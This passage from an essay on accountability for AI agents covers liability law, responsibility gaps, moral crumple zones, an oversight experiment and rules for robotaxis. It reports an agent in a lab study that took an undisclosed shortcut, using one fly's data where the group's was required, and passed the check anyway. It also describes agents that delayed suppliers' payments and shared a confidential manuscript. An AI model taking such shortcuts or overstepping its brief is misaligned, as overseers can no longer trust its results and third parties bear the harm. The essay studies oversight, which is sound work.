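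Other drafts set a standard closer to negligence. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Whether such a law displaced a rule like California's would depend on its final wording.

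Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). This proposal fits the haulier's case most closely, because the haulier never bought or used the agent that harmed it.

The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, takes account of who can pay. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that the bill would allow several kinds of claim against developers, including strict liability. A business that deployed the system could leave the case if the developer was available and solvent. Foreign developers would have to appoint someone in the United States to receive lawsuits before offering an AI system there, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary. Otherwise, a victim might have a good claim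 against a company that American courts could not easily reach.

Ohm wants strict liability for developers, and so does the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Its *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) describes a rule for catastrophic harm under which victims would not have to prove a defect. Businesses and individuals that use a model would be exempt. If several developers had contributed to the model, each would be liable for the whole loss, so victims could collect from any developer that had the money, and the developers would divide the cost among themselves. This would protect victims if one developer were insolvent, but not if the loss were more than all the developers together could pay.

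### Charging for disasters before they happen

Suppose a developer has $100 billion, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its AI agents will cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. Even under perfect strict liability, the developer can lose only its $100 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million a year, or 1% of the expected harm. Insurance cannot cover the rest, because no insurer could pay $10 trillion.

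In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts make developers pay for the risk of a disaster when a smaller accident reveals it. The developer would compensate the victims of that accident and also pay punitive damages, a sum beyond the harm the victims suffered. Weil would combine this with strict liability for the developers of advanced AI systems and with compulsory insurance.

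Suppose the weakness that could lead to the disaster also has a 10% chance each year of causing a $5 million accident. The developer's expected liability is $990 million a year too low. An accident happens once every ten years on average, so each one should cost the developer an extra $9.9 billion. The developer can afford that, and now has a reason to fix the weakness before it leads to the disaster.

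Weil would set the extra damages highest when preventing the small accident would also make the disaster less likely. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the damages with a superficial repair, such as blocking the particular mistake that led to the lawsuit, and leave the larger danger as it was.

American law would be a serious obstacle. In the example, the punitive damages are 1,980 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case. American courts also usually reserve such damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, whereas Weil wants them to apply to developers who were neither malicious nor reckless. Legislation could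 change some of this, but an ordinary law cannot overrule the Court's interpretation of the Constitution.

The extra payment also depends heavily on the estimated chance of disaster. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the right payment in the example is about $990 million instead of $9.9 billion. Experts might easily disagree by a factor of ten about the chance of an event that has never happened, and a jury would have no good way to choose between them. Weil's defenders can answer that ordinary liability also implies an estimate, since it charges the developer for only 1% of the expected harm. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks doing nothing is neutral, but it doesn't make any particular figure reliable.

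A bigger problem is that the proposal works only if small accidents happen first and become known. A disaster may come without a smaller accident before it. A developer facing a $9.9 billion penalty for a $5 million accident would also have a strong reason to settle quietly with the victims or conceal the cause, so courts could use the method only alongside strict rules on reporting accidents.

The proposal is most convincing for dangers where the same flaw causes both frequent small harms and rare large ones. For other dangers, Shavell's list of remedies includes direct safety regulation, which requires a company to take precautions beforehand, however much it could pay in damages. But the regulator has to know which precautions to require.

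### Liability compared with shared fate

Liability can give an absent owner a reason to take more care with a full ship, because damages normally rise with the number of victims, while a captain's own danger does not. It can also make the owner pay for harm to the coast, even if the captain is unhurt. It can apply at the same time to the developer, the firm and anyone else whose decisions contributed to the harm. Liability can therefore match the harm to other people better than shared fate does, up to the limit of what those parties own.

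But liability comes late. Under the new EU directive, a victim has three years to start a claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, usually within ten years of the product reaching the market. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year treats a payment due in five years as if it were 62% as large. If also only one victim in four can prove a claim, a company that is liable in theory for all the harm acts as though it bore about 16% of it. A captain who steers towards a reef is in danger whether or not anyone can prove fault.

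A liable party can also pass on the loss by contract, as well as through insurance. Software suppliers commonly limit what they owe a business customer to the fees it paid over the previous year. If the importing firm pays €12,000 a year for its agent, such a clause leaves the developer with at most 15% of the €80,000 loss. The Future of Life Institute's *Product liability model bill one pager* (2026) would cancel contracts that move a leading AI developer's liability onto other businesses. LawAI has advised Congress to consider limiting powerful developers' ability to make others cover their losses. Under either change, developers could still raise their prices, which would spread the cost across all their customers.

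Being liable also doesn't let an absent person see what is going wrong. Hand set out his formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while the man who should have been looking after it was ashore. The barge hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull below the waterline. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak and call for help, so it sank. Hand decided that the owner should have had somebody on board during working hours, and made the owner bear part of the loss.

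The owner had money at stake, but the barge needed someone who could see the water coming in. Liability gives an absent owner a reason to pay for that person. If the importing firm had to compensate suppliers for losses like the haulier's, it might have someone who knows the suppliers look at the agent's list of delayed payments before Friday.

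## Fairness, and blame without control

If the importing firm keeps what its AI agent saves while the haulier loses a contract, the result seems unfair even if no other arrangement would have prevented the loss. The fairness argument starts from that reaction and holds that whoever imposes a risk on others for gain should carry part of the loss. The evidence from banks, ships and drones can't refute this argument, because it is about how people behave. But people who use the argument can easily put the loss on the wrong person.

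### The builder and the house

About 3,800 years ago, the laws of the Babylonian king Hammurabi required a builder to be put to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, call this the best risk-management rule ever. They want everyone whose actions might harm others to have some exposure to that harm, which they call "skin in the game".

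Two of their reasons are about results. A builder knows more about the foundations than the customer or an inspector does, and so can hide a weakness, but has less reason to hide it when exposed to the risk. Exposure also removes people who take bad risks, as crashes eventually take reckless drivers off the road. Separately, they object on moral grounds to people who keep the gains from a risk and pass the losses to someone else.

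Their mathematics shows how much a manager can gain from an AI agent while outsiders bear the losses. Suppose the manager gets a €500 bonus for every month in which the agent costs outsiders nothing. The bonuses stop after the first loss, but the manager keeps the earlier ones. If the chance of a month without a loss is *F*, the manager can expect *F*/(1 − *F*) bonuses.

| | Frequent small losses | Rare large losses |
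|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss each month | 10% | 1% |
| Size of the loss to outsiders | €20,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Outsiders' expected loss per month | €2,000 | €10,000 |
| Bonuses the manager can expect | 9 | 99 |
| Total the manager can expect | €4,500 | €49,500 |

The rare large losses cost outsiders five times as much per month, yet the manager can expect eleven times as much money.

Taleb and Sandis would accept a payment instead of executing builders, if the sum is large enough to deter. They point out that the rabbis of the Talmud read "an eye for an eye" as a rule about compensation, partly because a blind man could otherwise blind other people without penalty. They also don't expect everyone to use what they sell, since a barber can't cut his own hair. But they say people who repair helicopters should be ready to take random flights in them.

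### Owning a risk

The philosopher Robert Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, has a milder rule for builders. He imagines a contractor named Ed who agrees to finish a college dormitory by 15 August. Ed works carefully, but an unlikely series of strikes, accidents and bad weather delays him. Adams thinks Ed did nothing wrong but still owes the college an explanation and an apology, and that the college may fairly pay him less. Ed chose the subcontractors, ordered the materials and set the schedule, so he owns the risks that came with those decisions. The subcontractors also own some of the risk, but less than Ed, because each controls only one part of the project.

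Adams draws on a principle that the legal philosopher Tony Honoré called "risk-distributive justice". If a person stands to gain from an uncertain situation, it is fair for them to bear the losses too, provided they have some control over the situation or chose to enter it. Adams adds that Ed could object to a contract that made him pay for delays without giving him a reasonable chance of profit.

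Bearing a loss in this way does not imply blame. Honoré (1998), in *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*, gives the example of someone who unavoidably trips another person. They are not to blame, but should still apologise, help the other person up and get them treatment if needed. Honoré also notes that people take credit for luck. A business manager gets credit when the market happens to move the right way, and discredit when it doesn't.

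Under Honoré's principle, the importing firm and the developer should bear losses from the agent because they profit from it and chose to use or sell it. The reviewer earns the same wage however much the agent saves the firm. Making the reviewer pay for the ovens would therefore be unfair in the same way as Ed's one-sided contract. The firm could offer the reviewer a share of the savings, but that would give them a reason to approve suspiciously cheap suppliers.

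### Bad luck, and losses that help nobody

Suppose two builders lay equally weak foundations, but only one of the houses falls. Hammurabi's law punishes only the builder of that house. Philosophers call it moral luck when we judge people partly by things they could not control. Taleb and Sandis discuss it using two equally reckless drivers, only one of whom kills a pedestrian, and conclude that the other driver's conduct was just as bad. If they are right, the two builders also acted equally badly, even though the law that Taleb and Sandis admire punishes only one of them.

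A fallen house is a good reason to investigate its builder, but a poor reason to punish one who worked carefully and was unlucky. This holds even if, as a defender of the law could say, nobody can see weak foundations until the house falls. Liability for accidental injury also depends heavily on things outside a person's control, as Keating (2006) observes in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*. *Moral and Legal Responsibility* (1990), a University of Pittsburgh dissertation, argues that liability without fault fails to respect people as people who make choices, because they can't plan around liability they can't predict.

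This objection is much stronger for a person facing one accident than for a firm running an AI agent. If each of 1,000 payments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming a supplier, the chance of at least one harm is about 63%. The firm can't tell which payment will go wrong, but it can predict that one probably will, so it can set money aside. Taleb and Sandis make the same point about anyone who takes a small risk thousands of times and then calls the result bad luck.

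Charging firms for the risk they impose, rather than for the accidents they cause, would remove most of the luck. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of costing a supplier €20,000. Each could pay €20 a year into a fund that compensates any supplier who suffers the loss. Every firm that imposes the risk would then bear part of its cost, even if it never causes a loss. New Zealand does something like this for injuries. A public scheme pays accident victims regardless of fault, partly from levies on employers and vehicle owners, and victims generally can't sue for compensation.

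The other objection to Hammurabi's rule is that the builder's death doesn't help the owner's family, and many penalties for overseers don't help the victim either. If the contractor docks the reviewer's bonus and keeps the money, the haulier is still €20,000 short, whereas a €20,000 payment from the firm would cover the haulier's loss. Both arrangements raise somebody's exposed share, but only the payment compensates the victim. Shared fate has the same defect as the docked bonus, because a captain who drowns with the passengers does nothing to reduce their loss. Fairness therefore supports compensation much more clearly than it supports putting an overseer in danger.

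### Responsibility gaps

Compensation doesn't settle who did wrong, and when a machine that learns causes harm, nobody may have done wrong. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them could predict and control what it did. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways neither could have predicted, and Matthias argued that holding either of them responsible would then be unjust.

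Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose a weapon that picks its own targets kills soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers had warned that it might act unexpectedly, its commander did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because somebody has to be responsible for killing in war.

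An army could try to solve the problem by naming an officer for each weapon, who would go to prison if it killed unlawfully. The officer would have a great deal to lose, but no more control over the weapon than before. The appointment might still be useful if it gave the victims' families someone who had to explain what happened, but it would be wrong to conclude that the officer was the one who did wrong. Naming someone to bear the risk can close a gap in accountability or liability, since an institution can decide who has to explain or pay. But whether someone deserves blame depends on what they knew and could do, so naming them can't close a gap in blame.

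Often there is no gap, because somebody made the important decision earlier. The manager at the importing firm could have delayed payments to new suppliers. If the firm names the reviewer as the person responsible, the manager's decision is harder to see. Baum and colleagues prefer to speak of a control gap. They see the task as building systems whose risks are morally acceptable, rather than finding someone to blame afterwards.

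### The crash of Air France Flight 447

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator can take the blame when an automated system they only partly controlled fails. The operator protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash.

One of her main cases is Air France Flight 447, which was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. Ice crystals blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed. The autopilot couldn't work without that measurement, so it disconnected and left the pilots in control. The flight computer also turned off the protection that normally stops a pilot from stalling the aircraft.

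An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. One of the two junior pilots, probably in a panic, pulled the nose up. The angle should have been about 3 degrees, and the wings would stall at 10, but little more than a minute later it had reached 23. The other pilot tried to take over, but the controls of an Airbus don't let one pilot feel what the other is doing, so neither realised that one was pushing forward while the other pulled back.

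When the angle reached 41 degrees, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped warning of a stall. Each time a pilot began to lower the nose, which was the correct action, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

French investigators attributed the crash to several causes, including the frozen sensors, the way the aircraft presented information, poor training and the crew's mistakes. According to Elish, American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Some mentioned further down that Airbus had known about icing in these sensors and had started to replace them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

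She thinks the rules for automated flight encourage this kind of blame. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when a handover goes badly, the failure can only count as the pilot's. American regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight, as they did when pilots controlled far more of it. Meanwhile, pilots who mostly watch an autopilot get less practice at flying by hand.

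Recovery should have been easy while the aircraft was still above 30,000 feet, and Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to react. Some criticism of them was therefore fair, but it left out the people who had designed the controls, delayed the new sensors and planned the training. The pilots faced the same danger as their passengers, but this neither prevented the crash nor kept the pilots from taking most of the blame.

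The courts eventually took a very different view. In 2023, a French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter, finding some imprudence but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026, an appeals court convicted both companies and held them "solely and entirely responsible", as DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reported. Both said they would appeal. The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000, which together is less than €2,000 for every person killed. The companies' penalty, imposed 17 years after the crash, was trivial compared with what the pilots had lost.

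Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Because of a software error, it displayed that it had delivered no dose, so technicians sometimes gave another. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones mainly in the days after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate. Her evidence is a few well-known cases and their press coverage, so it can't show how common moral crumple zones are.

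### Exposure should not exceed control

Elish's cases suggest that whenever an overseer must share the losses, their exposure should not exceed their control. Let *c* be the share of the expected loss that a person could have prevented by reasonable steps, with the information, time and means they actually had. An employer or court that assigns exposure to that person should then keep *s* at or below *c*.

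Suppose half of the agent's bad payments reach the reviewer only after the bank has sent them, and the log has enough detail to spot one in ten of the others. The reviewer's *c* is then 0.05. The €800 bonus meets the condition because its *s* is about 0.01. Losing a job worth €30,000 gives an *s* of 30,000 ÷ 110,000, or 0.27, which is more than five times *c*. The contractor could correct this by reducing the penalty or, better, by giving the reviewer more control.

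The condition limits each person's share of the loss but doesn't determine how to divide the loss between them. The manager could have prevented almost all of the loss with a delay on new suppliers, and the buyer could have prevented much of it with a clearer instruction, so their values of *c* add up to more than 1.

Control over whether to run a risk at all also counts. The firm could have decided not to use the agent, so its *c* is 1, and strict liability for the firm passes the test even if the firm took every sensible precaution. If the reviewer had resigned, the contractor would have hired someone else and the agent would have made the same payments.

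### Monitoring a drone with one option left

People's sense of responsibility only roughly matches how much control they have. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how it changes when software limits an overseer's options. They recruited 280 people online and analysed the results of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone. In every video the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the participant then had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all.

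A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants had six, four, two or one action available. The correct action was always available in the first nine flights. In the last flight, every action led to a crash, so every participant experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with statements about who was morally responsible.

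| | One option | Two, four or six options |
|---|---|---|
| Felt own responsibility for a crash | Lower | Higher, with no significant difference among the three groups |
| Correct decisions | More | Fewer, with no significant difference among the three groups |
| Speed of decision | Faster | Slower, with no significant difference among the three groups |

Participants with one option also felt that they knew less and had done less to cause the crash. They could still refuse the option, but refusals were rare in every group, at fewer than one decision in fifty. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups. Faas and colleagues did find a significant difference in ratings of the AI system's responsibility between participants with one option and those with six, although they describe those ratings as unchanged in their summary.

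The safest design was therefore the one in which the overseer felt least responsible. This may not matter if the aim is only to keep drones in the air, but then the human's purpose is unclear. The experiment was a simulation with no real consequences, and most participants probably had little experience with drones. It also measured how responsible participants felt, which may not match their actual responsibility.

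The last flight shows how large that mismatch could be. Nobody could have prevented the crash, yet people who had two or more options felt more responsible than people who had one. They may have been thinking partly of earlier crashes that they could have avoided. Still, the result suggests that appearing to have a choice can make people accept responsibility, even when no option would help. Faas and colleagues warn designers against offering such false choices. An employer who offered them could create a moral crumple zone in which the overseer believes the blame is deserved.

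### Answering without being at fault

If an overseer has little real choice once an agent is running, it makes sense to look for responsibility at the point where somebody did have a choice. For Baum and colleagues, that point is when people write and revise the agent's rules. Those rules should cover what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't give an answer, and when it must hand a decision back to a person.

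In the example of the research leader's correspondence, the secretary agent declines several meetings over a week, each for a good reason, either because the slot was taken or because the request came late. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the declined meetings are with students who need supervision. The leader would never have approved that pattern, and no single decision revealed it. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people. Each of them had a plausible reason to see it, but sharing it with all of them is a serious breach of confidentiality.

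The leader did not foresee or control any particular message, so on Matthias's reasoning nobody may be responsible. Baum and colleagues reply that the leader has strict moral answerability, a duty to explain and justify what happened regardless of fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for a harm only if they had a chance, in that situation, to respond to the reasons against it. Maximilian Kiener, one of the four authors, answers that an earlier chance is enough. The leader could take precautions when writing and revising the rules, which is already a way of responding to those reasons.

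The neglected student can therefore demand an answer from the leader, even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent declined a particular meeting. The leader might justify the pattern by showing that the other commitments were more urgent. Or the leader might offer an excuse by admitting that the rules were inadequate but explaining why nobody could reasonably have foreseen this. Blame is appropriate only if both the justification and the excuse fail.

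| What went wrong | Who must answer | Who may deserve blame |
|---|---|---|
| The rules were reasonable and the agent followed them, but harm still occurred | The leader | Nobody |
| The leader wrote poor rules or never inspected the results | The leader | The leader |
| The rules were good, but the agent did not follow them | The developer, and possibly the leader as well | The developer, if it was careless |

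Two people can each be fully answerable for the same harm. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that holding one person more responsible leaves less responsibility for another. Their view has an advantage over naming a single person who is exposed to the risks, because the leader's duty to answer doesn't excuse the developer.

On this account, the leader still depends on luck, but now in whether the rules happen to cover the problems that arise rather than in how the agent handles one message. That could make bad luck look like fault, since any gap in the rules looks like negligence once it has led to a problem. Baum and colleagues answer that the leader has a duty to explain whether the cause was bad luck or fault, and that a good excuse prevents an unforeseeable gap from becoming a reason for blame. They regard some exposure to luck as part of taking on any role.

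Their answer is convincing about blame but less convincing about who gets questioned. If two leaders write identical rules and only one of their agents happens to send a manuscript to a rival, only that agent's leader has to explain the harm. A university could reduce this difference by examining a random sample of agents' rules and logs each year, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

Answerability is also a limited remedy. It gets the student an explanation but not the missed supervision, and Baum and colleagues leave compensation as a separate question. They also recognise that rules and inspection records can give the appearance of control without the substance, and they say people should wait to use a system that can't be overseen properly. An employer may also dictate much of what goes into the rules. A leader who had to use the agent on the university's terms could easily become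 a moral crumple zone if listeners treated the duty to explain as an admission of guilt. Any penalty that follows the explanation must still meet the condition on exposure and control.

Baum and colleagues confine their account to one person supervising their own agents, so it must be extended to cover the importing firm, where several people share the work. The haulier could ask the manager why the agent had permission to delay bills, and ask the developer why the agent treated other people's wages as spare cash. The reviewer would only have to explain what the log showed and what they could have done about it in a minute and a half.

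## Who could hold authority over an AI agent

Several people may owe the haulier an explanation for its late payment, but someone must also have the authority to decide what the agent may do next and to stop it. That authority could belong to the agent's user, a hired reviewer, a named executive, the firm that deploys the agent, the developer, the people the agent might harm, or even the agent itself.

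### Seven candidates for one payment agent

The table shows how each candidate rates in the importing firm's case. "Match" means how closely the candidate's losses track other people's, and "independence" means having no interest in whether a payment goes ahead.

| Candidate | Exposure | Match | Knowledge | Power to intervene | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User (the buyer) | Job and reputation | Weak: low prices earn praise, and the haulier's loss costs the buyer nothing | Knows what the instruction meant, but may not see what the agent did | Strong before the agent starts, weak afterwards | Low: wants the goods |
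| Hired reviewer | Bonus or job | Weak: missed errors count, needless freezes do not | Sees only the log | Can freeze a payment that the bank has not yet sent | Partial: the firm can replace the contractor |
| Named executive (the manager) | Career, and in some industries a fine | Depends on which harms the executive must answer for | Broad but second-hand | Strong: sets limits, pays for checks, can withdraw the agent | Low: gains from the savings |
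| Deploying firm | The deposit, and any damages | Good if the law makes it pay for outsiders' losses | Holds most of the records, but scattered among its staff | Strongest over how this agent works | Low: profits from the agent |
| Developer | Claims and lost customers | Weak for one haulier, better for a fault that affects thousands | Knows the model, but not the suppliers | Can change the agent for every customer | Low: profits from use |
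| People affected (the haulier) | Its own loss | Complete for itself, none for the firm | First to notice that the money is missing | None, unless the firm or the law provides some | Independent of the firm, but not impartial |
| The AI agent | None of its own | None | Has a record of every step, but may misjudge what matters | Can stop and ask, if its training and instructions lead it to | Depends on the developer and the firm |

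No candidate does well in every column. The firm comes closest on exposure and power, but it has to act through employees who have much less to lose. Candidates with power also tend to lack independence, because the people who control the agent are mostly those who make money from it. The haulier doesn't make money from the agent, but it would always put getting its own invoice paid first.

The developer and the firm control different things. If the agent tends to delay bills when an account runs low, the developer can correct this for every customer at once. Only the firm can decide that its agent may spend €5,000 on a new supplier but not €60,000.

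Outsiders also need to know who is responsible for an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking each agent to a person or company that can answer for it, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. The link need not be public. More than one party may bear some responsibility, including the employee who uses the agent, the managers who review its actions and the company. With such a link, the haulier would know whom to ask about its money, but that person would gain no additional control over the agent.

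### Why the reviewer gets the blame

The developer, the manager, the buyer and the contractor had made most of the decisions that led to the deposit before it appeared in the reviewer's log. But an investigator who works backwards from the lost money reaches the reviewer first, and can picture the click that would have stopped the payment much more easily than a missing rule that could have prevented it.

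The payment also looks more suspicious afterwards than it did at the time. Suppose one in every thousand payments is bad, and the reviewer checks 300 a day. The reviewer recognises 60% of the bad payments, which is optimistic given the log, and wrongly suspects 5% of the good ones. A reviewer who froze every suspicious payment would stop about 15 good payments a day and one bad payment every five or six days. For each bad payment stopped, about 83 suppliers would have a good payment delayed.

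The firm would soon ask the contractor for fewer freezes, and the reviewer would learn to let doubtful payments through. The reviewer therefore keeps this authority only by rarely using it. But after a large loss, the reviewer looks like the person who could have prevented it, because they had a freeze button.

### What biologists could catch

More time and a better log would help the reviewer, but even experts who have both can be misled by an agent's results. *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, describes Passi and Singh's fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there test whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks properly. They set a task, let the agent run without watching it continuously, and then examine the results and the record of its steps.

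One task used video of fruit flies near a small light that turned on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across the group. Instead, it used the speeds of just one fly. By chance, these were close to the group's averages, so the answer was within the permitted error and the team at first thought the agent had succeeded. They discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

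The answer was correct, so this mistake would not have been exposed by repeating the measurement, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, or by paying the overseer for accurate results. But the same shortcut could easily have given a wrong answer with different flies.

In another task, the agent had to work out when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher could check the result quickly by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. These alternate as a fly walks, so a plot without that pattern means there is an error. But the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the code will still run and the plot will still look plausible. Passi and Singh report this as a danger the researcher knew about, not as a mistake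 the team had missed.

The laboratory was a favourable setting for oversight. The researchers had designed the tasks, knew the right methods and could go through the record after the agent had finished, yet they were still fooled at first. The fieldwork shows how an expert can miss a mistake but not how often, because it covers a handful of cases and doesn't measure how many errors the team missed.

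Reading everything an agent did is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, almost twenty times as long as the reviewer at the importing firm has for each payment.

The team also debated how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions, because too much detail could amount to solving the task for it, while too little left it to choose the method. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions but cost less to run. Overseers can therefore prevent some mistakes before the agent starts, but only if they know which mistakes to expect.

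Passi and Singh conclude that developers and deploying firms must share oversight, or users will become moral crumple zones. They want firms to specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its access or demand that it redo the work, and to give those people time for the job. At the importing firm, someone who inspected only the results might find a full warehouse and low prices. They would discover that the haulier had not been paid only by checking the steps the agent took to keep the account in credit.

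### A taxi without a driver

Lawmakers have already had to decide who is accountable for driverless taxis, which nobody on board controls. The passenger could be hurt in a crash, but the people who can influence the car work in an office, sometimes on another continent.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* describes these helpers, based on answers from seven American companies in early 2026. A helper gives a car guidance or approves a course of action when the car cannot proceed or its software is uncertain how to. Helpers generally do not steer, brake or accelerate, although Tesla's can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo, which provides more than half a million rides a week, says its helpers do not monitor cars for problems. Its software requests help and can reject the advice, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance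 workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

A helper in this system is unlikely to catch a danger that the software misses, because the car will not send a request for help. The helper can also make things worse. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a helper gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies had assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but Waymo's did not in this case.

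Half of Waymo's helpers work overseas, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Signals take about 250 milliseconds to travel between them and the cars, compared with 150 for helpers in the United States. A car moving at 30 miles per hour covers about 11 feet in 250 milliseconds, which matters much more for steering than for answering a question about a blocked road. None of the seven companies would disclose how often their helpers intervene, so outsiders cannot tell how much the cars depend on them for safety.

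| Place | Who can intervene remotely | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, under the 2024 Act | Staff of a licensed operator | The company authorised for the self-driving system, with separate duties for the operator |
| Germany | A technical supervisor | The owner pays for damage regardless of fault, and the supervisor answers for their own mistakes |
| California | Remote drivers and assistants | The manufacturer |

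Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company answer for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. If the car still needs somebody ready to take over, that person is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives itself. Each company must also nominate an individual, who can face prosecution if the company withholds safety information from the authorities or gives them false information. The nominee therefore risks punishment for dishonest reporting, which one person can do a lot to prevent, rather than for every crash. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

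German law has required driverless vehicles to have a named human technical supervisor since 2021. The supervisor must be able to approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes and to switch the vehicle off, but does not have to watch it constantly. The supervisor can be liable for carelessness, but the vehicle's owner must buy insurance that covers the supervisor too, so most of the financial risk falls on the owner.

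In the United States, individual states make most of these rules. Since 1 July 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law may speak to its remote operator but issues the notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, according to the *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car was dangerous, and may lose its permit if it doesn't.

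California also gives some power to people at the scene. The rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) require companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. They also let local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. A firefighter can see that a car is blocking a fire engine even if the car's software detects nothing wrong. After robotaxis obstructed emergency crews in Texas, the state introduced licensing and required emergency plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

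Earlier, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, and it was reluctant to do so, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). When the company Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV instead got the company to agree to halve its fleet. That October, a driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged them 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused a video of the crash before it showed the dragging. Cruise never got its driverless permit back, and its owner, General Motors, ended the taxi service.

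The 2026 rules let the DMV restrict where and when a company's cars drive, or how many it operates. A milder penalty can give a company more reason to take care if regulators are more willing to use it. For example, a 20% chance of losing $50 million is an expected loss of $10 million, twice the expected loss from a 1% chance of losing $500 million.

On 11 November 2026, the DMV used a penalty of this kind when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into an active construction closure (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). Waymo paused driverless freeway rides everywhere but kept operating on city streets. The company says its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Even if the average is that good, the cars may have a particular weakness around roadworks.

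It was also the second restriction of the year. Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones even after the company made corrections following similar incidents in May. Waymo had money and reputation at stake, but that was not enough to produce a working repair. The DMV can keep the cars off freeways until Waymo demonstrates one, which protects people in the meantime.

### Rules that name an accountable person

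Under the EU's AI Act, a company that uses a high-risk AI system will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The developer must design the system so that these people can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it. The Act's fines are aimed at companies, not at the employees who oversee the system.

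The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that buys kitchen equipment probably does not count as high-risk, so the importing firm would have to make its own arrangements.

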